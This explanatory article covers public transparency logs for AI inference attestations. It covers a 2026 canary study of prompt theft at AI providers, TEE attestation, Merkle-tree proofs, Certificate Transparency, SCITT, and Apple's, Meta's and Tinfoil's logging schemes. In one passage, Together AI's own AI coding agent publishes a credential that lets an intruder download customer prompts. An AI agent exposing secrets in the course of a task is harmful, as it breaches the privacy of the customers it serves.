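# Transparency logs for AI attestations, and whether publishing proofs holds model providers to account

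## What problem would a public log of AI attestations solve?

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but whose entries nobody can change or remove without being detected. Browser makers have relied on such logs since the 2010s to catch wrongly issued web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm which website it has reached. An attestation is a statement of which software a processor has loaded, signed with a key built into that processor. Several companies that sell access to AI models already produce attestations for the machines that process customers' requests. A public log of these attestations would let others find out later what software the machines had been running. Such a log could also hold statements about how a company trained a model or how the model scored on a safety test. Whether publishing these statements would hold companies to their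 claims is a separate and harder question.

An AI customer sends text to somebody else's machine and sees only the reply. In November 2026 a security company published measurements of what can go wrong between the request and the reply.

### The canary investigation

From July to November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. They hid unique web links and credentials in the prompts as bait, which security people call canaries. Much of the bait was working keys to Amazon's cloud service that opened empty accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that each secret existed in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant somebody had read that prompt, and Dragos could trace the attempt to the model, router and privacy setting involved. Moore (2026),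 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

Some of the prompts were sent under a promise called zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider agrees not to keep prompts or answers after serving a request. Customers often buy this through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. A customer can tell OpenRouter to use only endpoints with a ZDR policy, where an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter's documentation page *Zero Data Retention* defines the policy as not storing a customer's data for any period of time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same promise to eligible customers who buy from OpenAI directly.

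OpenRouter displayed each provider's data retention policy as stated in the provider's own terms. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that such arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software handling their requests enforces it.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that, in the most serious finding, attackers had been copying requests inside three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took a couple of hundred cloud keys, each of which the researchers had sent in a single request to a single provider. The attackers copied every request from a few short windows in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. Some keys came from requests that the provider had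 rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic where it first arrived. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR. Real customers' prompts passed through the same machines, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI inference offered the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One router quietly forwarded some of its customers' traffic to that marketplace. Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links in over half of the prompts addressed to the lab's models, and in roughly two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its full link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Dragos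 had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt.

Several companies then supplied details of their own. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, admitted on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and had stored the links and opened some of them (anoni.net community, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that prompts from June and July had leaked. The company had been collecting samples of customers' prompts for software testing, and Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that one of its AI coding agents published a credential that gave access to the collection. An intruder downloaded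 the samples, including five planted decoys. Earlier in the month, Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) had described a breach at another host, Fireworks AI. Kang notes that Notion, the customer whose chats leaked, disclosed that Fireworks had kept data despite a ZDR contract.

OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified every customer the incidents might have affected. The 125 endpoints stayed on the platform without the ZDR label. Some belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. An endpoint must pass "appropriate assurances and validation" to get the label back. The announcement does not list the endpoints, and by 1 December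 OpenRouter had not named the three providers either. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, based on a post on X. KBY Technologies points out that neither company has made clear whether the three breached hosts Dragos reported are the three providers OpenRouter dropped.

A customer of these services could have known almost none of this at the time, because a reply looks the same whether or not somebody copied the prompt. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that a prompt might take and found a system it could not identify on several hundred of them. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models read) to every prompt. So the customer does not know whose machine answered, what program it ran, whether the model was the advertised one or a cheaper substitute, what text the model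 received, or what the machine kept.

Canaries, such as keys or links planted in a prompt, help with only part of this problem. If a planted key is used, someone must have read the prompt. But a thief may wait before using the key, and a provider may store prompts without ever opening the links in them, so the absence of an alert proves very little. A canary also reveals a leak only after it has happened, and it doesn't identify which program leaked the prompt.

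### One request, step by step

Alternatively, the machine can produce evidence before the customer sends the prompt. Two standard tools make this possible. A hash function, written $H$, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this holder signed exactly this message.

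The hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the core of the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, debugging features do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed document proving that it is running the expected code.

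Take an invented provider, Brightwater, that promises ZDR, and a clinic that wants a summary of a patient's notes.

1. Brightwater publishes the source code of its server program, compiles it and installs the result on a machine with a TEE.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software that it loads: boot code, operating system, server program. In a common design it folds these into a single running value $r$, so that each new component $c$ changes $r$ to $H(r \,\|\, H(c))$, where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The final value, $m$, is the measurement. Swap, add or reorder a component and $m$ comes out different.
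3. The server program, now running inside the TEE, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The public key, $pk$, can go to anyone. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. The clinic's software sends a random number $n$. The chip signs $m$, $H(pk)$ and $n$ together, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed statement is the attestation.
5. The clinic's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that $n$ is the number it has just sent, which rules out an old attestation. It compares $m$ with a measurement that it already accepts. Then it hashes the public key that Brightwater's machine sent and compares the result with the $H(pk)$ in the attestation.
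6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the notes with $pk$ and sends them. If anything fails, it sends nothing.

The clinic needs the first comparison in step 5 to know which program it is encrypting the notes for. It needs the second because Brightwater could otherwise fetch a genuine attestation from a properly configured machine and receive the notes on a different one. Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protected area must include the GPU too. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have the necessary features built in.

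If the provider in the late-October breach had worked this way, with everything that decrypts prompts inside the TEE, the attacker would have copied unreadable text. But services of this kind have still had security failures. Miller traces the breach at Phala to a server running in a developer bypass mode, and NEAR AI conceded in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder could have observed requests running in confidential mode.

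### What to compare the measurement with

The check depends on the accepted value of $m$, but the clinic can't tell from the hash which value to accept, because a hash doesn't reveal whether the program writes prompts to disk. A version of Brightwater's server that saves every prompt also has a valid measurement. If the clinic trusts Brightwater to supply the accepted value, the check shows only that Brightwater is running the program it chose.

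The value must be traceable to code that somebody has read. Ideally Brightwater uses a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. A reviewer can then read the source, check it for anything that stores or forwards prompts, compile it, compute $m$ and publish the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for something close to this. They say the owner of the data should be able to confirm that the program is a genuine inference system and audit where the data goes inside it. An owner who cannot do so has to trust the company that owns the model.

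Suppose the clinic does all this. Its software makes the comparison, gets a match and throws the attestation away. A law firm that uses Brightwater the same morning makes its own comparison, perhaps with a different machine and a different accepted measurement. Suppose Brightwater then wants to read the law firm's prompts, or a government orders it to. It can push an update to the law firm alone, with a new program and a new accepted measurement, run it for an afternoon and put the old version back. The clinic wouldn't notice, and the law firm probably wouldn't either, since its software would accept this update like any other.

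The law firm could have kept the attestation, and the chip's signature would still count as evidence months later. But without a dated record of which measurements Brightwater had approved and which source code each came from, Brightwater can say the measurement in that attestation came from a test build.

A public log supplies that record. Brightwater enters each approved measurement, with a pointer to its source code, before any machine runs that code, and the customer's software rejects any measurement missing from the log. To run a special version for the law firm, Brightwater would then have to add an entry that the clinic, the firm's rivals and any security researcher can read. The log can also hold past attestations, so that an auditor can check next year what ran on a given day. Public logs have this role in Miller's description of private inference.

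A log does not prevent theft. Encryption to a TEE, rather than the log, would have helped against November's thieves and snooping resellers. The log is more relevant where a provider's own systems kept the data, as with MiniMax's link scanner and Together AI's test samples. The companies described both as ordinary engineering, and customers could not see either. If MiniMax had served its models from a TEE, the scanner could have read prompts only by running inside the TEE or by receiving them from a program that did. Either arrangement would have left a trace in the measured code. If MiniMax had also published that code, a reviewer who examined it could have found the trace before Dragos found the symptoms.

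### Three different claims

The software running on a server is better suited to attestation than anything else a provider might put on record, because the chip is present when the program loads. But a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are often stored in a file separate from the program. The measurement of the program covers the weights only if the program hashes them as it loads them and rejects any that do not match the expected hash.

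To support claims about which data, method and amount of computing power it used to train the model, Brightwater has to save evidence during training, such as hashes of the data and of intermediate versions of the weights. An attestation from today's server can't verify these claims because training, which can take months and thousands of chips for a large model, ends before the clinic sends its first prompt.

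Brightwater might also claim that the model refused 98 per cent of the requests in a test of dangerous behaviour. A chip could attest that a certain program produced that figure from weights and a test file with particular hashes. The attestation would not show that the test was a good one, or that Brightwater had not run it forty times and logged the best result. The score also applies to the clinic's own service only if the weights that earned it have the same hash as the weights that answer the clinic's prompts.

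### What accountability requires

"Accountability" is a loose word, so it helps to pin it down. In the sense used from here on, a provider is accountable for a claim when four things are true:

1. The claim is on record, in a form that the provider cannot quietly edit later.
2. Somebody checks it.
3. If it is false, whoever finds out can show this to others, who need not take the finder's word for it.
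4. A consequence follows, such as lost customers, a penalty under a contract or a fine.

A log is designed for the first of these and can help a good deal with the third. It does not determine who will check or who will act.

The events of November 2026 meet this test only partly. The ZDR promises were on record in terms of service and settings pages, which companies can rewrite. Customers had no record they could consult of what the servers did with prompts. Dragos checked by sending baited prompts over four months. The weak point was showing the result to others, because the evidence is mostly in Dragos's own records and Dragos withheld the names of the breached hosts. Outsiders mostly have to take its word, though the admissions from MiniMax and Together AI make that much easier.

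The consequence still came quickly, because OpenRouter had worked with the researchers and could drop providers. This suggests that accountability doesn't always need public proof. It may be enough to convince one company with that power. But this helped people outside OpenRouter less, since someone who bought directly from one of the three dropped providers could not tell from OpenRouter's announcement or Dragos's that their provider had been dropped.

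## How does a transparency log work, and what does it prove?

The simplest way to commit publicly to a list is to publish a single hash of it. Anyone who keeps the hash can later fetch the list, hash it again and compare the two hashes to check that the list hasn't changed. This works for fifty entries but not for a billion, because the clinic's software in the Brightwater example would have to download them all to look up one measurement. Log operators avoid this download by using a Merkle tree. They hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

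### A tree of eight entries

Say the log holds eight entries, $e_1$ to $e_8$, each giving a measurement that Brightwater has approved and a pointer to its source code. The hashing rules most logs follow come from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one rule for entries (the leaves of the tree) and another for the nodes above them:

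$$\text{leaf} = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, \text{entry}) \qquad \text{node} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. Write $h_3$ for the leaf hash of entry 3 and $h_{1..4}$ for the node that covers entries 1 to 4. The tree looks like this:

```
                    R8
             /              \
         h1..4              h5..8
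        /     \            /     \
    h1..2     h3..4    h5..6     h7..8
    /  \      /  \     /  \      /  \
   h1  h2    h3  h4   h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The extra byte prevents a forgery. Without it, somebody could join $h_3$ and $h_4$ end to end and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry. Its hash would be $h_{3..4}$, which is in the tree. With the byte in front, a leaf and a node made from the same 64 bytes have different hashes.

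The operator signs the root, $R_8$, together with the number of entries. This signed statement is a checkpoint.

Now the clinic's software wants to know whether $e_3$ is in the log. It has $e_3$ and the checkpoint, and the operator sends it three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{1..2}$ and $h_{5..8}$. The software then works its way up:

1. $h_3 = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e_3)$
2. $h_{3..4} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$
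3. $h_{1..4} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..2} \,\|\, h_{3..4})$
4. $R_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, h_{5..8})$

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. The three hashes are the inclusion proof. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the log, the operator would have to break the hash function by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A proof for a log of $n$ entries therefore needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

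### From six entries to eight

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the list at one checkpoint. It doesn't protect against an operator who rewrites the list before signing the next checkpoint. To detect a rewrite, the clinic needs to compare two checkpoints.

Suppose it saved one when the log had six entries. Six is not a power of two, so the tree is lopsided. The rule is to split the list after the largest power of two smaller than $n$, here after entry 4, which gives

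$$R_6 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, h_{5..6})$$

Two entries later the root is

$$R_8 = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{1..4} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, h_{5..6} \,\|\, h_{7..8}))$$

The operator sends a consistency proof, which consists of the hashes $h_{1..4}$, $h_{5..6}$ and $h_{7..8}$. The clinic's software rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the signed checkpoints, the first six entries have not changed, and the software has confirmed this without seeing any of them. Laurie and colleagues give the proof's maximum length as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, so a billion-entry log needs at most 31.

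Now suppose entry 3 records a build that Brightwater would like to forget, and the operator swaps in a harmless $e_3'$ after the clinic has saved $R_6$. The swap changes $h_3$, and with it $h_{3..4}$, $h_{1..4}$ and the new root. The operator can sign the altered root, $R_8'$, without difficulty. But when the clinic asks for a consistency proof, the operator has to send some value for entries 1 to 4:

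- If it sends the original $h_{1..4}$, the old root comes out right, but the new one comes out as $R_8$, and the checkpoint has $R_8'$.
- If it sends the altered $h_{1..4}'$, the new root comes out right, but the old one no longer matches the $R_6$ that the clinic saved.

No value passes both comparisons unless the operator can break the hash function.

All of this depends on somebody having kept $R_6$. A customer who first connects after the swap has no copy of it to compare. An operator could also maintain two trees and show them to different people, a fraud known as a split view. To guard against this, some logs have outside witnesses countersign their checkpoints.

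### What a browser checks

Browsers rely on only part of this system, the logs' signed timestamps. A certificate authority, a company that issues web certificates, first sends a draft of each new certificate to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, and the authority usually embeds these timestamps in the finished certificate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded timestamps from two different logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. At least two separate companies must run those logs, and Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements.

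In the original design, a signed timestamp is only a promise to add the certificate to the tree, normally within 24 hours. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that no major browser checks inclusion proofs itself. This is partly for efficiency and partly for privacy, because a browser that asks a log for a proof about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting.

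A log operator in league with a dishonest certificate authority could sign the timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log. Treitz modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that there are none. In the basic design, a victim can be sure of identifying the guilty authority only if the logs are honest. An additional check in Chrome removes this assumption for the certificates it covers. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the timestamps they encounter, and Google looks for the matching certificates in the logs.

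Honest operators have broken the promise too. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), written for the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, says that several important logs have missed the deadline. Let's Encrypt therefore planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 in favour of a newer design, in which the operator returns the timestamp only after adding the submission to the tree.

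An AI service could avoid the privacy problem if its server sent the log entry, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint along with the attestation. The clinic's software would check everything locally and never contact the log. Version 2 of Certificate Transparency lets web servers do much the same, though Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted that version.

### Four meanings of "verified"

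When a company says that outsiders can verify its log, it may mean any of four things. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide from a project that maintains open-source log software, separates them:

1. **Inclusion.** A given entry is in the log.
2. **Append-only growth.** A later checkpoint contains everything that an earlier one did.
3. **A common view.** Everyone sees the same entries.
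4. **Truth.** The entries are correct, or at least are not evidence of wrongdoing.

People often do one or two of these checks and believe they have finished. The widest gap is between showing that everyone sees the same log and showing that its entries are true. Software can test inclusion, growth and a common view without understanding a single entry, because all three are properties of the list. The hash function accepts any string of bytes. If Brightwater logs the statement "this program stores no prompts" and the program stores every prompt, the inclusion proof is still valid, the log still grows correctly, and every customer sees the same false sentence.

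Logging a statement does make it harder to disown. Valsorda, the engineer who proposed the newer certificate log design, describes a log as a way for its operator to stake its reputation so that other people can check the entries later, by hand if necessary. But if nobody checks until the damage is obvious, the log can help reconstruct what happened but won't have prevented the damage.

The people who check the log are called monitors, and they need to download all of it to be sure they haven't missed an entry. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, but because the tree stores entries in order of arrival, no short proof can show that an entry is absent or that a list of search results is complete. Suppose the law firm that shares Brightwater's servers asks a search service for every measurement approved for its account, and the service returns four entries with valid inclusion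 proofs. The firm can't tell from those proofs whether the service left out a fifth. A monitor that downloads the whole log can detect an omission, because it can rebuild the root from the entries it received, and the root would come out wrong if one were missing.

Search services for certificates have been unreliable. *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, cites studies in which five popular monitoring services did not always return complete results. Users can avoid these services by copying the logs themselves, but that is hard. According to Aas, one section of a Let's Encrypt log, covering six months of certificates, takes up 7 to 10 terabytes. Readers trying to copy entire logs have repeatedly overloaded the databases, and the limits that operators imposed in response made copying slow. Newer logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each,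 which ordinary web caches can serve efficiently. Transparency.dev describes its *Verifiable Index*, a search service meant to let users check its answers, as experimental.

An AI log that holds only approved software versions can stay small. A provider that released a new build every day would add 365 entries a year, and a laptop could check them all. A log that kept every attestation from every machine would be much larger, and its size could make it hard to check.

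### Who can tell whether an entry is true?

Downloading the entries is no use to somebody who can't judge them. Transparency.dev compares four existing logs on this point:

| Log | What an entry contains | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A web certificate | The owner of the domain, who knows which certificates they requested |
| Go checksum database, for packages in the Go programming language | Package name, version and hash | Anyone, by looking for a version with two different hashes |
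| Sigstore, for signatures on open-source software | An identity, a certificate and a signature | The holder of that identity, who knows what they signed |
| USB Armory firmware log | Source code version, build tools and hash of the finished program | Anyone, by compiling the source and comparing hashes |

The checks that anyone can run are also fairly narrow. If a Go package has a single hash, everyone gets the same package, but it may still be malicious. Rebuilding the firmware proves only which source code it came from.

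Who can check a log entry about an AI model depends on what the entry claims. If it ties a server's measurement to public source code and the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the code and compare the measurements, as in the USB Armory case. If Brightwater keeps the source secret, only Brightwater and any auditor it gives access to the source can check the entry.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers of downloadable models sign each release and record the signature in Sigstore's log. Users can then tell that the file they downloaded is the same one everybody else received, and a publisher that watches the log can notice a signature it never made. As evidence of the risk, the paper cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Any of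 these tokens might have let a stranger upload a model under somebody else's name.

This protects publishers and users against an impostor but gives users little protection against the publisher. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that readers must take a model card, a publisher's description of its own model, at face value. Logging the card would fix its wording and date, but readers would still have to trust what it says. Outsiders can't even repeat the simplest check on a closed model, because they have no file to hash.

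Brightwater's claim that its model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests falls in between. Someone with the weights and the test file could rerun the test. An ordinary customer could only send similar requests and see whether the rate looks plausible. This is weaker evidence, because Brightwater may serve a different version or recognise the test.

Certificates have an advantage here because the domain owner knows whether an entry is true, did not write it, and suffers if it is false, since an impostor could use the certificate to pose as the owner's site. For most claims about a closed model, the only party that knows the truth is the provider, which wrote the entry. Customers have a reason to check but no access. A log alone does not solve this problem. Either the provider must publish enough for outsiders to repeat the work, or someone outside the company must get access and put their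 own name to what they find.

### A general design for signed statements

A log built for certificates can't record an outside tester's findings. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT for software, but the design allows statements about anything and treats Certificate Transparency as a special case.

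The design has three main parts. A **signed statement** is a claim about some object, signed by an issuer, with labels that identify the issuer and the object. A **transparency service** runs the log. A **receipt** is the service's signed proof that the statement is in the log. For Brightwater's test score, the process would go like this:

1. Brightwater writes that the model whose weights have a certain hash refused 98 per cent of the requests in a certain test. It signs the statement and sends it to a transparency service.
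2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. The policy must itself be in the log, so that an auditor can later repeat the checks.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt.
4. Brightwater attaches the receipt to the statement and gives both to the clinic.
5. The clinic's software verifies the receipt without contacting the service.

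*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, specifies the last step for the same kind of tree that Certificate Transparency uses. The software combines the statement with the hashes in the receipt to compute a root, then checks the service's signature on that root. The preferred format leaves the root out of the receipt, so that software cannot check the signature without doing the hashing. The document's sample receipt, for the last entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes, which in the tree above would be $h_7$, $h_{5..6}$ and $h_{1..4}$.

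A receipt is better evidence than the older certificate timestamp because the service must add the statement to the log before it releases the receipt. But the service does not evaluate the statement's content. Birkholz and colleagues write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer." An issuer may encrypt a statement, or log only the hash of a document that is too large or too sensitive to send.

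SCITT lets several issuers make statements about the same object, even if those statements conflict about what is true. For example, a university laboratory that repeated Brightwater's test and measured 91 per cent could log its result under the same label. A customer looking up the model would find both figures and have to decide whom to believe.

Issuers can also log some statements and hold others back. Birkholz and colleagues advise recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops Brightwater from showing one customer a claim that nobody else can see, but it doesn't reveal the thirty-nine test runs that Brightwater never mentioned.

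A receipt shows that a statement existed by a certain time, but not when it was written, because statements may enter the log in a different order from the one in which their issuers signed them. If Brightwater logs its pass mark on Monday and its score on Friday, the log proves that the pass mark was published before the score, but Brightwater may have run the test the week before.

In 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore over SCITT partly because SCITT was at an early stage and its developers described it as unsuitable for production. According to the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the SCITT architecture became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. By late November a companion document on how programs submit statements and fetch receipts had passed technical review and was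 with the editors.

The same list has 39 related documents, nearly all of them drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit. Close to half concern AI agents or models. Their subjects include records of what an agent did, records of requests that a model refused, test criteria logged before a test begins, and a link between released model weights and the attested machine that loads them. The working group has not adopted any of these, so a provider that wanted to log claims about a model today would have a standard envelope for the claims but no agreed wording.

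## What do AI services already log about the software that answers users?

Apple, Meta and several smaller companies have built systems for logging AI software without waiting for agreed wording. The best documented is for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In its design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to an append-only log of measurements of all the code that runs on PCC. The log covers every production build, meaning every version that handles real users' requests.

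### One request to Apple's cloud

Suppose somebody asks an iPhone to summarise an email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced what happens next by taking apart the software on Apple's devices. Together with Apple's own description, their work gives this sequence:

1. A program on the phone decides whether a local model can do the job. In their tests on a Mac, proofreading stayed on the device and summarising went to the cloud. The device doesn't tell the user which, and no setting restricts it to local models.
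2. The phone takes a one-time token from a batch it has already collected. The token proves that the phone may use the service. Apple issues tokens with blind signatures, a method that prevents the signer from recognising later what it signed, so a token doesn't reveal whose phone it came from.
3. Apple's load balancer, the system that spreads work across machines, offers the phone a small set of machines that are ready. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
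4. The phone checks each machine's certificate and attestation and compares the attested measurements with the releases in the log. It drops any machine without a match.
5. The phone encrypts the request and locks the key to it with the public keys of the machines that passed.
6. One of those machines decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Step 4 is client enforcement, in which the user's software refuses to deal with a service whose evidence is not in the log. If Apple built a version of PCC that saved prompts, it would have to log that version, leaving an entry for anyone to find, or phones would send it nothing. With an ordinary privacy promise, the service keeps running whatever the company publishes, and somebody has to notice that something is missing. Chrome has similar power over certificate authorities because it rejects certificates that lack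 timestamps from certificate logs.

Anonymous routing also makes it harder for Apple to target a particular user with a special build. Brightwater, in the earlier example, could log such a build, send only the law firm's requests to it and hope that nobody examined the entry. Apple's load balancer assigns requests without information about who sent them, so a special build would receive emails from whichever users' requests happened to reach it.

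Apple also writes the software that performs this check, and could remove the check in an update. But it would have to install that update on users' devices, where researchers can take it apart. Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on a device and confirmed that one of its programs validates the attestations.

### What outsiders can inspect

The log holds measurements, so a researcher also needs the software itself. Apple promises to publish each build within 90 days of its log entry or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Phones can use a build as soon as it is in the log, so it may handle requests for up to three months before an outsider can examine it. Apple can't publish a cleaner version instead, because its measurement wouldn't match the one in the log.

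Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the builds and run one in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has released the source code of some parts, including the program that enforces the log check on users' devices, and offers $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on PCC. Apple's security guide has an appendix on the protocol for communicating with the log, according to a contents list recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Apple likens the log to the one it uses for iMessage encryption keys.

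Researchers can't rebuild PCC from source. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple has released only part of the source, that the builds are not reproducible, and that the published programs lack the internal names that would make them easier to read.

In one experiment, the researchers blanked out the signature on a longer-lived token that travels with each request, and Apple's servers still answered. The published source code checks that signature, but the check seems to be switched off. A setting may explain this, since the security guide has a chapter on properties that Apple can configure at runtime. The flaw didn't expose anybody's prompts, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. But somebody who had only read the source would have wrongly concluded that the servers reject such requests.

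InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple announced at its 2026 developer conference that PCC would expand beyond Apple's own machines to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software, that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and that it will publish all the binaries (compiled programs). Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to guard against supply-chain tampering. Not all of these protections were in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to phase them in during a preview over the summer.

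### WhatsApp and Tinfoil

Meta's counterpart is Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise messages that are otherwise end-to-end encrypted. The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Before a new version goes live, Meta sends its hash to Cloudflare, which adds a timestamp and returns a signature. The WhatsApp app has Cloudflare's public key built in and connects to a machine only if it provides a valid signature for everything it has loaded.

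Meta describes this log as "a simple log maintained by a third party", without a Merkle tree. Anyone can fetch the latest entries from Cloudflare, but the log can't provide the consistency proofs described earlier, which require such a tree. The app therefore relies on Cloudflare's signature and good behaviour, though Cloudflare does have its own reputation to protect.

Meta logs an unusually broad range of items, including programs, the identities of authorised machines, models, and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text). Eligible researchers may inspect the programs, but the models and prompts stay private. An outsider can therefore see that Meta has logged a new model without learning what changed. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited the system, rated the lack of reproducible machine images a high-severity problem.

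Meta also needs a way to withdraw versions of the Private Processing software. An entry stays in an append-only log permanently, even if someone later finds a security hole in the software it describes. If the app checked only whether a version was in the log, an attacker could bring back the flawed one. Entries therefore expire, after weeks for the base machine image and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of revoked versions every three hours, and the app checks it before connecting.

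Tinfoil, a smaller company that sells access to AI models running in TEEs, lets outsiders inspect more. It publishes all the code that runs inside its TEEs. The code-hosting service GitHub compiles each release, computes the expected measurement and records it in Sigstore, the public log for software signatures. Tinfoil's client software fetches that measurement, compares it with the machine's attestation and stops the connection if they differ. Tinfoil acknowledges that the log entry doesn't prove that the compiled program matches the public source, and it makes the machine image reproducible so that an auditor can rebuild it and check.

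Tinfoil's client verifies only one machine, a router that decides which model server gets the request. The router verifies that server before forwarding anything. The router's measured program fixes the source of acceptable code for each model, so Tinfoil can't point a model at different code without publishing a new router. PCC machines verify one another in much the same way. This design saves the client work, but a reviewer has to read the router's code as carefully as the model server's.

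### Services that publish less

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for mobile users. For the first release, Google had an external auditor check the design and planned to add further transparency and attestation mechanisms later. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed several parts of the system, including the cryptography of a component called T-Log. But *OpenPcc*, a comparison of several such designs, found neither source code nor binaries available for inspection.

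In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related requests. Existing checks on zero data retention traffic examine each request separately. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The announcement explains who can see the content but doesn't mention attestation or a public log. Software still has to read the prompts to find misuse, and customers would have to trust OpenAI's account of what that software does.

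Anthropic has so far published only a design for a service, in the guide it wrote with Pattern Labs. TikTok has released the code of its Private Verifiable Compute. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes how that system uses remote attestation but doesn't mention a log.

| System | What goes into a log, and where | What outsiders can inspect | Does the client refuse unlogged software? |
|---|---|---|---|
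| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of every production build, in Apple's public log for PCC | Binaries of every build, source of some parts | Yes |
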